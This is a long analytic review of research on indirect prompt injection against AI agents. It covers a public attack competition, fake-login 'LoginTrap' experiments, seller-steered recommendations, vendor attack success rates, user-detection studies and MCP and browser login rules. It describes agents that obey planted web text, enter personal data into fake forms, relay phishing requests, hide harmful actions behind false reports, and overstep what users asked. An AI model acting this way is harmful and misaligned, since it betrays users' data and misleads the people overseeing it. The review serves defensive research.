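A scan of the web can find only attacks that are already online. In a red-team test, researchers play the attacker, so they know what text an agent read and can check what it did next. They have to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack, and they usually count the agent's own actions rather than its requests to the user.

### What goes into an attack success rate

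Researchers give the agent a legitimate task, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages, and place the attacker's text somewhere in the material it has to read. They define a successful attack in advance, for example as the agent forwarding a file to a stranger. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet this definition.

Test results depend heavily on how a test defines success. If an attack succeeds only when the agent itself sends Nora's calendar data to the forum commenter, then an agent that asks Nora for her password counts as a failed attack, even though the commenter could get into her account if she answers.

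Measured success rates also depend on whether a test counts single attempts or repeated ones. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card, the developer's safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost always succeed, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

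Three studies define success in very different ways. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used fake login pages to get personal data from web agents. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a seller's text can change what an assistant proposes to its user.

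| Study | What counts as a successful attack | Does success depend on the agent's message? | Does a user reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Usually a harmful action plus a message that hides it | Yes, in 34 of 41 scenarios | No |
| Guo and colleagues | The agent enters personal data in a fake login form | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | The user approves the option the attacker chose | Indirectly, through the user's decision | Yes, but a language model plays the user |

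### A competition that rewarded concealment

Gray Swan AI, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, held the competition over three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was breached at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

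The 41 scenarios covered coding agents, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and assistants with tools such as email. In 32 of them, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge then scored the agent's final message to the user. Seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second.

The judge always checked for concealment, meaning that the message gave no hint of the attack. Some scenarios also required a false explanation. In one, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker had to make the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that the five-star review had been posted.

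A relayed request can't be concealed from the user, because it works only if the user sees it. Under one of the published scoring guides, an attack fails if the agent asks for confirmation before running a planted command. That rule suits a contest about hidden attacks, where a question might alert the user, but in relayed phishing the question can be how the attacker gets the password, payment or approval. The agents also had only one turn each, so no user could have answered.

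The competition shows that an outsider's text can control what an agent says about its work as well as what it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its message also satisfied the judge. For Opus 4.5, the message satisfied the judge in about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. In the remaining cases, the message may have mentioned the planted instruction, or it may only have lacked the false excuse that the scenario required. Either way, a user can't treat agent narration (the agent's description of what it is doing or asking the user to approve) as an independent check on the agent.

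The success rates don't carry over to relayed requests. An agent might be easier to steer into asking a question than into acting, because checking with the user looks careful. It might also be harder, because a request for a password is conspicuous. The competition produced no data on either possibility.

A hostile page could succeed with more than one visiting agent in 200, because the 0.5% figure includes every failed attempt by people who were still looking for an attack that worked. A real attacker would publish only the version that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

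The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Whether an attack works across models matters for web pages because a page's author usually can't know which agent will read it.

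Other features of the contest made the attackers' job easier than usual. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that some of them normally run alongside a model. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

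Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the contest, and several developers whose models took part helped to design it. Participants saw only anonymous model names, arranged differently for each person, so they couldn't deliberately go easy on a sponsor. However, the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on what they chose to try.

### LoginTrap and the false requirement

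LoginTrap, published in August 2026, is closer to Nora's case because the bait is a login. Guo and colleagues copied 80 real web pages about travel, shopping and other subjects, and added a pop-up to each. The pop-ups made logging in seem necessary to continue, and had a button that led to a login page the researchers controlled. The researchers then gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks on these pages, such as finding or comparing information. The pop-ups didn't vary with the task, since a real attacker wouldn't know what a visiting agent had come to do.

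Each agent also received invented personal data as background to its task. An attack succeeded if the agent entered some of this data in the fake login form.

The first experiment used Browser-Use, an open-source browser agent, with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agent clicked through to the login page in 93% of runs and entered personal data in 86%. In the second experiment, Guo and colleagues kept GPT-4o and compared Browser-Use with two agents of different designs, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. The average success rate was 79%, ranging from 68% to 89%.

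Most of the agents that reached the login page but entered nothing had not recognized the attack. They left the form incomplete, stopped early or went back to the original task. The test allowed only five steps per run, which may have stopped some slower agents before they entered any data. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most likely to finish what they had started, which made them worse at protecting data.

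Guo and colleagues suggest that Skyvern's component for validating progress may help the attacker, because once the login is part of the plan, the component helps to complete it.

Guo and colleagues tested each page nine times, running three tasks three times each. With Browser-Use, every page obtained data at least once from each of the four models. A few pages failed in all nine attempts against Skyvern and LiteWebAgent.

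The 86% and the competition's 8.5% can't be compared directly, so they don't show that a false requirement works ten times as well as a command. The competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, whereas Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen and improve their pop-ups before the test began. Two of the four models they tested, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were old by August 2026. The experiment also starts with the agent on a page the attacker controls, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would end up on one.

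No user takes part in LoginTrap. The agent already has the data and gives it away without asking, so the attack is silent theft rather than a relayed request. Nora's agent, however, didn't have her password. An agent in that position has to give up, find another way or ask the user, and if it has already accepted that the login is necessary, it has a reason to ask. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, so how often agents would ask is unknown. But agents accepted the login in 93% of runs, which suggests that it isn't hard to convince them a login is necessary.

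### Why a search for commands can miss it

Some defences look for text that gives an AI system orders. An order to drop its task and send a file somewhere is suspicious on nearly any page. The LoginTrap pop-ups instead claim that the website requires visitors to log in, and leave the agent to work out what to do.

Honest websites routinely make the same claim. Guo and colleagues cite a survey that found login pages on about 359,000 of the million most popular sites. True and false claims may use identical words. A filter that blocked every such claim would make much of the web unusable for agents, while one that allowed them all would also allow the false ones.

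The filter can't tell from the sentence alone that the claim is false. It would have to know whether the site really requires a login for this task, and whether the form belongs to the company it appears to belong to. In Nora's case, it would have to know that her calendar session was still active. Software could find that out by checking the calendar connection, but not by analyzing the forum comment more closely.

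Guo and colleagues tried defences in the task instructions, the agent's standing instructions and the supervision of its actions. They report that these reduce the leakage without eliminating it, but give no rates. They want future defences to check whether the user's original task requires a login, as well as whether a page looks suspicious. Finding the date of a seed swap on the forum, for example, doesn't obviously require a password. The calendar is a harder case because adding an event sometimes does require a login.

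### Assistants that propose what a seller wants

The October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing a relayed request. It concerns proactive agents, which offer suggestions and further help without waiting for an instruction each time. Wang and colleagues point out that most earlier tests measure only the agent's behaviour, such as which product it recommends, so they also recorded whether the user said yes.

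In each episode, a user had to choose among three options in areas such as travel, shopping or software. The attacker provided one option and controlled only some text attached to it. It couldn't see the user's private information, alter the public facts about the options or give the agent new permissions. The agent, GPT-5, read everything and could make one proposal. Another language model, playing the user, then decided.

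Wang and colleagues ran this in three existing test environments for proactive agents, with six different models as the user. They compared neutral provider text with text meant to steer the agent. These are the averages across the six simulated users:

| Environment | Agent recommended the provider's option: neutral text / attack | User approved it: neutral text / attack |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% / 99.8% | 9.5% / 86.9% |
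| TGL | 47.5% / 95.6% | 15.9% / 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% / 73.5% | 27.0% / 60.6% |

Under attack, the agent argued for the provider's option using information about the user that the provider never saw. In PARE, where the agent could consult the user's notes, it almost never used them to argue for that option when the text was neutral, but did so in 99.8% of episodes under attack. The fake shop in Radware's demonstration also took its theme from the user's request, but in PARE the agent could draw on the user's requirements and past experience.

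Linking the option to the user's needs mattered more than enthusiasm. With GPT-5 as both agent and user in PARE, the user approved the option in 43.8% of episodes when the text merely promoted it. Approval rose to 79.9% when the text also had the agent link the option to the user's needs. With offers of follow-up help but no such link, approval fell to 34.0%, although the agent recommended the option almost every time. Under the full attack, which included both the link and the offers, approval reached 88.2%.

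Wang and colleagues also showed simulated users 43 sets of saved proposals, some of them altered. The users accepted 90.7% of the proposals that correctly matched the option to their needs and rejected every proposal with the wrong configuration, including a version of more than 500 words. An attack of this kind therefore seems to need a request that makes sense to the person who receives it, as an expired calendar session did to Nora.

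A smaller experiment allowed up to five exchanges between agent and user. The provider sought, for example, attendance at an event, unpaid work or a recurring commitment, and each of the 25 tasks gave the user some reason to hesitate. With GPT-5 acting as both agent and user, full approval rose from two tasks (8%) without the attack to six (24%) with it, though these are small counts. When the user resisted, the agent kept supporting the provider's goal in 31.3% of its replies, compared with 20.8% without the attack.

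These proposals count as relayed requests, but they are quite different from phishing. The provider's options were genuine and compatible with the user's core requirements, and nobody asked for a password or moved any money. The user had asked for help with a choice, so they expected a recommendation. The risk was that they might accept a worse or more expensive option because someone had manipulated the advice. Approval was lower when the provider's option was weaker than the alternatives, but it stayed above zero in every setting where results were broken down by quality.

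The other large gap is that models played the users and no people took part. Wang and colleagues say their approval rates don't estimate how real users behave. A model has no savings to lose. Real people might be more suspicious, or they might read less carefully, and only experiments with people can settle that. The study also used established forms of injection and didn't try to measure how easily they get past an agent's defences, so it is best read as evidence about what can happen once the agent has started to follow the provider's text.

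### What the system cards report for browsers

Developers publish their own attack success rates, and the recent ones for browser agents are very low. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* gives a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an adaptive automated attacker given 100 attempts per test environment. Without those safeguards, the rate was 8.0%. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the rate was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes, but warns that in some cases the newer model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

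Zero out of 129 is a strong result, and much better than the screen-operating figures for Opus 4.6 only months earlier, even if the tests differ. It doesn't prove immunity, because even if the scenarios were a random sample of similar attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2% could easily produce no successes. Attackers also look for whatever the testers left out, rather than choosing attacks at random.

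OpenAI's figures don't isolate browsers, because the planted instructions could arrive through emails, web pages, files, code or tool output. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average attack success rates of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for the three GPT-5.6 models, from a 3 August 2026 update to their system card. These rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in everyday use. Comparing them with Anthropic's zero would mean little because the attacks and scoring differ.

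These percentages don't show whether a deceptive message to the user counts as a failure. A card that Anthropic published in June 2026 sorts its prompt injection tests into external red teaming, a live bug bounty, coding, computer use and browser use. It has no separate heading for messages to the user, though the browser tests could count them.

In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The same doubt applies to these results. If Gray Swan scored the test like the competition, stopping to ask the user a question would probably have counted as a successful defence.

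OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes an attacker who targets the agent in the browser "instead of phishing humans". This description fits silent theft well but ChatGPhish badly, because the ChatGPhish attacker misled ChatGPT to phish the person reading the summary. An agent could record zero failures on a test that counts only its own harmful actions and still relay the commenter's request for Nora's password.

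## Experiments on whether people notice a misled agent

If an agent relays a stranger's request, the last safeguard is the user's suspicion. In February 2026, Li and colleagues published the main experiment on how often users become suspicious. They built HAT-Lab (the Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a simulated workplace where people do ordinary tasks with a working agent that the researchers have compromised in advance.

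The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research studies. Of these, 87% used AI frequently or every day, and 89% had a university degree. Each did three of nine tasks, and every task contained an attack. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had carried out the planted attacks in 98.9% of test runs, so nearly every participant must have had an agent that carried out at least one.

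In five tasks, text planted through indirect prompt injection made agents favour one job candidate, misjudge a programmer's code, put an odd foreign spelling in a cover letter, report an alarming depression score for a patient who wasn't severely depressed, and invent citations. In the other four, the attack corrupted the agent's memory or one of its tools. These attacks led one agent to recommend a malicious software package, another to mention the user's heart surgery in a flight booking, a third to email personal data to a stranger and delete the evidence, and a fourth to overstate the fare of a ride service's competitor.

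For each task, participants later said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. To identify an attack correctly, a participant also had to describe how it worked.

Each participant received one of three warnings. The first was a notice shown once at the start, like a cookie banner. The second was a small icon and reminder beside every reply. The third was an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced suspicious output, and the user had to acknowledge it before continuing.

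### Where the 8.6% comes from

| Warning | People, according to the method section | People, according to the result tables | Noticed something odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 101 | 183 | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | 103 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% |

Correct identification rose from 2.7% with the one-time notice to 17.2% with the alert.

Across the whole sample, 14.1% of participants perceived the attacks, according to one of the paper's later tables. The abstract gives the rate among participants as only 8.6%, but that figure is for the group with the weakest warning.

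The 8.6% figure seems to be a share of tasks rather than people, because no whole number of people out of 183 or 101 gives that rate. If 183 people did three tasks each, that makes 549 tasks, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. The other two rates fit 36 and 45 out of 180 tasks, and the three groups together then give exactly 14.1%. In another table, 85 people, or 28% of the sample, perceived an attack. So people noticed something in about one task in seven, and more than a quarter noticed something at least once. That is still poor, but much better than the abstract suggests.

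The mismatch in group sizes is more serious. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned participants to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their result tables use groups of 183, 60 and 60, and only the sizes in the tables reproduce the published rates. They don't explain the difference. Random assignment would let readers attribute the gaps between groups to the warnings, but if the researchers recruited some people later or moved them between groups for the analysis, the groups may have differed in other ways.

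If the larger and smaller groups were nonetheless comparable, chance is unlikely to explain why the one-time notice did so much worse than the other two warnings. But the alert beat the constant reminder by only nine tasks out of 180, which could easily be luck, so the claim that interruption works best for getting people to notice has little support.

Two features of the design also make the rates hard to interpret. No group had an honest agent, so nobody knows how many people would have called a harmless answer questionable. An alert about suspicious output could also prompt some people to say "yes" without spotting anything themselves, though the rise in correct identification suggests that the alerts did more than that.

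The other problem is that the questionnaire alerted participants to the manipulation. After saying whether they had noticed anything odd about the cover letters, they read that one letter contained manipulated content and had to say how severe such a problem would be. Anyone who had read that would have been watching for manipulation when answering questions about the next task. People who had never heard of such attacks might notice even less.

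The severity question also weakens one of the paper's better-known claims, that people recognise risky tasks but don't act more safely. Participants rated the medical task the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. If the form for that task followed the published example, they gave the rating just after learning about the attack, so it can't show what they were worried about while doing the task.

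### Experts, costly checks and reassuring warnings

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which IT professionals noticed attacks less often than other users. The gap appeared under all three warnings, but it was only three or four percentage points, and they report no significance test for it. With the one-time notice, 6.8% of professionals and 9.6% of other users noticed the attack, a difference well within chance for groups of this size. In the task with the malicious package, no professional noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others, which is probably three people. Li and colleagues also say they gave the coding and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the others in that comparison may have known a fair amount about code.

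The strongest quantitative evidence for the paradox is that people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, while everyone else noticed 10.7%, a statistically significant difference. But the degrees could be in any subject, so they don't establish expertise in the task, and the people given the specialist tasks may well have had more degrees.

Skill did help in a different experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. Beginners fixed 16.7% of these faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the faults were bugs, not attacks. A programmer can find a bug by reading the code, whereas nobody can tell from reading Nora's login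 request that it began as a comment on a gardening forum.

HAT-Lab's results on the effort of checking are more useful for designers, if they hold up. When people got the alert instead of the one-time notice, the rate of noticing rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search. It rose much less for the taxi fares (7.9% to 15%) and the email task (9.3% to 15%). Li and colleagues conclude that an interruption helps when the user can check the output easily, as with a letter's format, and does little when checking means comparing itineraries or authenticating emails.

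About 20 people per task saw the alert, so 15% means three people. Nobody measured how much effort checking took, and the tasks differed in other ways. For example, a strange spelling was visible on the page, while the email agent had deleted the evidence. But the explanation is plausible. If it's right, an alert that made Nora stop might be enough, because she can open her calendar in another window and see within a few seconds that she's still signed in.

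Warnings may also make people feel safer even when they miss an attack. Participants who missed the attacks often said their trust in AI had increased, especially if they had seen the constant reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People who react this way seem to take a warning as proof that someone is keeping watch.

The support for this is thin. It consists of a chart and some comments, and the paper reports no test of whether the rise in trust differed between warnings. Among people who saw the alert, those who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). This difference is significant and fits the idea, but it isn't a measure of trust. The trust question also came at the end, when the questionnaires had apparently already disclosed the attacks. A rise in trust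 after that is strange and makes the answers hard to interpret.

### Why people trust an agent

Li and colleagues draw on several psychological explanations for this kind of trust that predate AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and check it too little. Fluent, confident language makes a source seem credible. A conversational style leads people to treat software as they would a person, politely and with the benefit of the doubt. An agent also takes over tiring work, and users would have to do much of that work themselves to check everything it does.

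Based on participants' comments, the researchers also offer the explanation that people were busy, which fits relayed requests particularly well. One participant had missed the risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". Only 24% confirmed having noticed the one-time notice. Others checked the first few results and trusted the rest. Nora is similarly busy, in the middle of adding an event to her calendar.

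Li and colleagues describe these habits as an escalation in which an agent proves useful, its user checks it less, and eventually the user relies entirely on its judgment. This is a conjecture, because each participant spent only about 40 minutes on the whole study and the researchers didn't measure trust from one task to the next.

The survey data are also largely inconclusive. In one table, people who noticed an attack had started with lower trust in AI than people who didn't, but in another, initial trust had no relation to noticing. People who found the output inconsistent with their expectations noticed far more attacks (24.3% against 6.9%), but finding the output inconsistent is close to noticing the attack itself.

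The evidence on confidence is stronger. In HAT-Lab, 75.3% of participants felt confident they could spot problems in AI output, and those with high confidence did no better than the rest. Dissanayake and colleagues found something similar among programmers, who rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the hidden fault remained.

A visible failure made those programmers more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden fault came straight after a task whose checks had failed, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. With one normal task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but if the effect is real, a warning won't do much to make users careful about a request that comes a day later.

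### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested whether people stop listening to an assistant that keeps misleading them, as would be expected if trust depends on experience. The four experiments had 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants.

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in the first three experiments was an AI model. The researchers had told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each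 conversation, and others never did.

This is how often the assistant changed the participant's mind in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Correct answers revealed? | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
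| Third | Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the answers became warier of a bad assistant, while those who didn't learn them treated it much like a good one. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row is not statistically significant, so there's no reason to think that being wrong made the assistant more persuasive. But right after being wrong four times in a row, it still talked almost half of these people out of a correct answer they were confident about.

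The victim of a relayed request gets little of this feedback. If someone uses Nora's password a month later, she still won't learn that the request for it was false, and by then the agent will have got many other things right.

In one version of the third experiment, the assistant stated an answer without discussion. That worked 17% of the time overall, compared with 42% for conversations. The difference matters for agents because they can discuss the requests they relay, as in the Bing Chat session where the assistant had an explanation ready for its link.

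Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either an AI model or another person, without being told which. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, the AI won 83% of disagreements and the human advisers won 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI models starts high and falls when they see evidence of mistakes, rather than building up through good service. That fits poorly with the escalation in HAT-Lab, although five short conversations are weak evidence of how people feel after a year with the same agent. Some AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues did say they had stopped checking once an assistant kept doing well.

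Being sure of the right answer made people harder to persuade, but rating themselves as experts in the subject did not. Nora is probably sure what day it is, but she may have no firm opinion on how long a calendar session lasts, and people were most easily persuaded on questions of that kind.

Suspicion didn't always change behaviour. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it still persuaded them 61% of the time. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them, and rated the two as about equally likely. A user who thinks an agent is just making mistakes may retype a password out of impatience, whereas one who suspects fraud would stop.

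These percentages aren't estimates of how many people would fall for phishing. Participants risked nothing by changing an answer about physics and got no reward for being right. Those in the first three experiments were students at one American university. People might well be more careful with their bank details, but they might be less careful when they have an errand to finish, which nobody in the experiments did.

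### From noticing to complying

No HAT-Lab task has the agent ask for a password or a login code. In the closest task, the agent recommends a malicious package, but the study reports only whether people noticed something odd, not how many would have installed it.

Noticing something wrong and refusing the request are separate outcomes. Nora might find the login request a bit strange but type her password anyway because she wants the event in her calendar. Or she might notice nothing and still refuse because she never types passwords into a chat. So we can't conclude from HAT-Lab's 8.6% that more than 90% of people would hand over their passwords.

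Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, come closest to measuring compliance. They told 15 people that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a chatbot to help set it up securely. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and harmful advice on the last two, such as choosing a very short password or leaving the drive unencrypted. Eight people followed all of the harmful advice and four followed some of it. People used the bad advice to complete 16 of the 30 compromised tasks.

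Most participants distrusted the advice to turn off the screen lock, which clashed with what they already knew. Many accepted bad advice about antivirus software and firewalls, which they understood less well. Distrust didn't reliably stop participants from following bad advice. One followed the firewall instructions and then wrote, "I have little confidence in their correctness." This participant had never set up a firewall and didn't know what else to do.

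Correct details made the chatbot's harmful advice easier to accept. People tended to trust it more when it gave accurate directions to a menu, even if what it told them to do there was unsafe. They would presumably also trust an agent more if it had just found the right date for a seed swap.

Fifteen people are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the set-up encouraged compliance. Participants were told to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice and had no internet access to check it. Lit and colleagues also altered the model directly instead of misleading it through a web page, and the chatbot gave advice but didn't ask anyone to send it a secret.

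A larger experiment did involve disclosure. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that either behaved normally or had instructions to collect personal information. The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more. The most effective ones offered emotional support and told short stories about other people's experiences, and their users saw little more privacy risk than people using an ordinary chatbot. Bing Chat had similarly used small talk to learn the journalist's name. In this experiment, though, the malicious instructions came from the chatbot's operator, and the information consisted of personal details that come up in conversation. People may be more willing to tell a friendly chatbot about their health than to give it a password.

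Approval experiments measure people's decisions directly, but the two most relevant ones concern actions an agent proposes rather than requests for secrets. One is the 80-person study *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In the other, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group that set its own rules for the agent, 148 of these unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them after the person had approved them.

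Yan's agent overstepped with no attacker involved, and the prompts described each action without recommending it. A relayed request would also give the person a reason to say yes, and it would come from the agent they had asked for help.

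## Product and protocol rules on asking for passwords and payments

If people often go along with bad requests from an assistant they trust, it makes sense to set rules in advance for what an agent may ask for. Standards groups and AI companies have written such rules for passwords and payments, most of them since mid-2025.

### How a connected tool asks a question

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, such as a calendar or a code repository. Elicitation is MCP's procedure for requesting information that a tool needs and only the user has. It first appeared in June 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Elicitation*, 2025), and its current rules are from the version announced on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

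When an agent calls a tool that needs more information, the tool returns a question and a short explanation of why the information is needed. The agent's software, called the client, shows this request to the user, who can accept, decline or close it. The client then repeats the original call with the user's response attached.

A tool can ask the user for information in two ways. In form mode, the client displays a simple form and the answers pass through the client. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids tools from using forms to request "passwords, API keys, access tokens, or payment credentials" (an API key is a secret code that lets one program use another). The ban covers secrets that grant access or authorize transactions, so a tool may still ask for a name or an email address. The journalist's name in the Bing Chat demonstration would not count as sensitive under this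 definition.

A tool that asks for a secret must use URL mode, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added in November 2025. The tool supplies a web address and the user types the secret on that page, so the secret never reaches the client or the language model. In their proposal for this mode, MCP developers argued for relying on established web security instead of handling secrets inside the agent's software.

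The client must also make clear which tool is making the request, show the full web address and get the user's consent before opening it. It must open the page in a way that prevents both the client and the model from reading what the user types. MCP recommends, but doesn't require, that the client highlight the site's domain and warn about suspicious addresses.

These rules offer less protection when a tool is malicious. The tool supplies the explanation for its request, and the rules don't require anyone to check that it is true. The rules ban tools from asking for passwords in forms, but MCP doesn't require the client to detect a form that breaks the ban. A user can therefore judge a malicious tool's request only by the tool's name and the content of the question, and can use a button to decline.

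The specification's section on phishing covers a different attack, in which one user of a legitimate tool gets another user to complete the first user's authorization. The tool must check that the same person starts and finishes the authorization. This check doesn't help if the address belonged to an attacker from the start.

### Why these rules don't reach a forum comment

The stranger who commented on Nora's gardening forum never connected a tool to her agent. The agent read the page and then asked for her password in an ordinary chat message. Because such a message isn't an elicitation, MCP's ban on password forms and its requirement to name the requester don't apply.

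This would be true even if the agent had fetched the page with an MCP tool. The tool would have returned the comment in the page's text and sent Nora no question for the client to label.

MCP's rules could apply if the comment led the agent to call the genuine calendar tool and that tool then asked Nora to sign in. The client would correctly name the tool and show its real address. Her password would be safe on that page, but she wouldn't learn that a stranger's comment had prompted the request.

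Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them in, such as code editors, similarly requires the agent itself to send the user to a web address for anything sensitive. If the program can't open one, the agent must find another safe method or abandon the operation. It may not use a form instead. The protocol's second version, which takes its elicitation rules from the July MCP specification, also requires the program to identify the agent that is asking.

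Nora needed to know that a stranger had prompted her agent's request. Identifying the agent wouldn't have helped, because she already knew it was asking. The rule covers only structured requests, so a developer could follow it and still have a model that asks for a password in chat after reading a hostile page.

### Logins in browser agents

The makers of browser agents set their own rules. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives the current rules for ChatGPT's browser, which runs on a remote computer. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* give the login rules, as of August 2026, for Claude in Chrome and for auto browse, the agent in Google's Chrome browser.

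| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Claude in Chrome | Chrome auto browse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | User types them into a separate sign-in form | Claude needs permission to enter sensitive information | Google Password Manager signs in, with the user's permission |
| Purchases | User confirms in the chat | Prohibited | User confirms or completes the purchase |
| Financial sites | Permission for any new site, by default | Permission first | Permission first |

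OpenAI has changed its approach to logins more than once. In its ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, users took control of the browser to log in, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the system captured no screenshots while they had control. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's cloud browser page ruled out logins and payments, and a task stopped if a site required either. By late August the cloud browser accepted logins, according to Notebookcheck.

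ChatGPT now pauses at a login page and shows the user a sign-in form. Before the form appears, a second AI model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user can also look at the site's address, a preview of the form and the live website. What they type goes directly to the remote browser, and the main model doesn't receive it.

This design would make the request in Nora's chat look out of place, because a proper login has its own form. The form keeps the password from the model, but if the agent has stopped at a fake login page, the form will still send the password to the page's owner unless the second model or the user spots the deception. OpenAI's page gives no error rate for the second model. Agents fell for fake login pages so readily in the LoginTrap tests that a backup check of this kind will probably be needed.

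The login also stays active until it expires. During a later task, a different page could mislead the agent into using the account without anyone needing the password again.

The sign-in form doesn't always appear. When the technology site MacStories tried the feature in August 2026 for *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, some login panels never appeared and the controls sometimes froze, though a simple login worked on an iPhone. Such failures are a security problem because someone who can't use the proper form has a good reason to paste the password into the chat.

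Google's method seems stronger against fake login pages. Google Password Manager signs in without sharing the password with Gemini, and password managers normally fill in a password only on the site it belongs to. It would therefore not fill in Nora's password on a copy of her calendar page, even if the copy fooled the agent. The method works only for saved passwords, and users can still type a password themselves.

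Anthropic's guide requires the user's explicit permission before Claude enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization, with no separate rule for passwords. The guide says this requirement applies in every mode, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the "Skip all approvals" mode, in which Claude doesn't pause to ask.

### Purchases and blocked sites

Anthropic has become stricter about purchases and more relaxed about financial sites. In the first pilot of its Chrome extension, in 2025, users could approve a purchase, but Claude could not visit financial sites, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. In March 2026, Anthropic still blocked banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges by default. By July, it was blocking adult and pirated content but only asking for permission before Claude opened a financial site. The August guide prohibits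 making purchases or handling sensitive card data, whatever permissions the user has given.

If that prohibition holds, a scam page can't get Claude to pay for a useless licence key. The page could still get Claude to tell the user she needs the key, and she could then buy it herself.

The guide also prohibits Claude from "Completing instructions from emails or web content". If Claude always followed this rule, relayed phishing would end. But the rule seems to describe how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and training can't guarantee that behavior. A ban on visiting certain sites is easier to enforce, since ordinary software can compare an address with a list.

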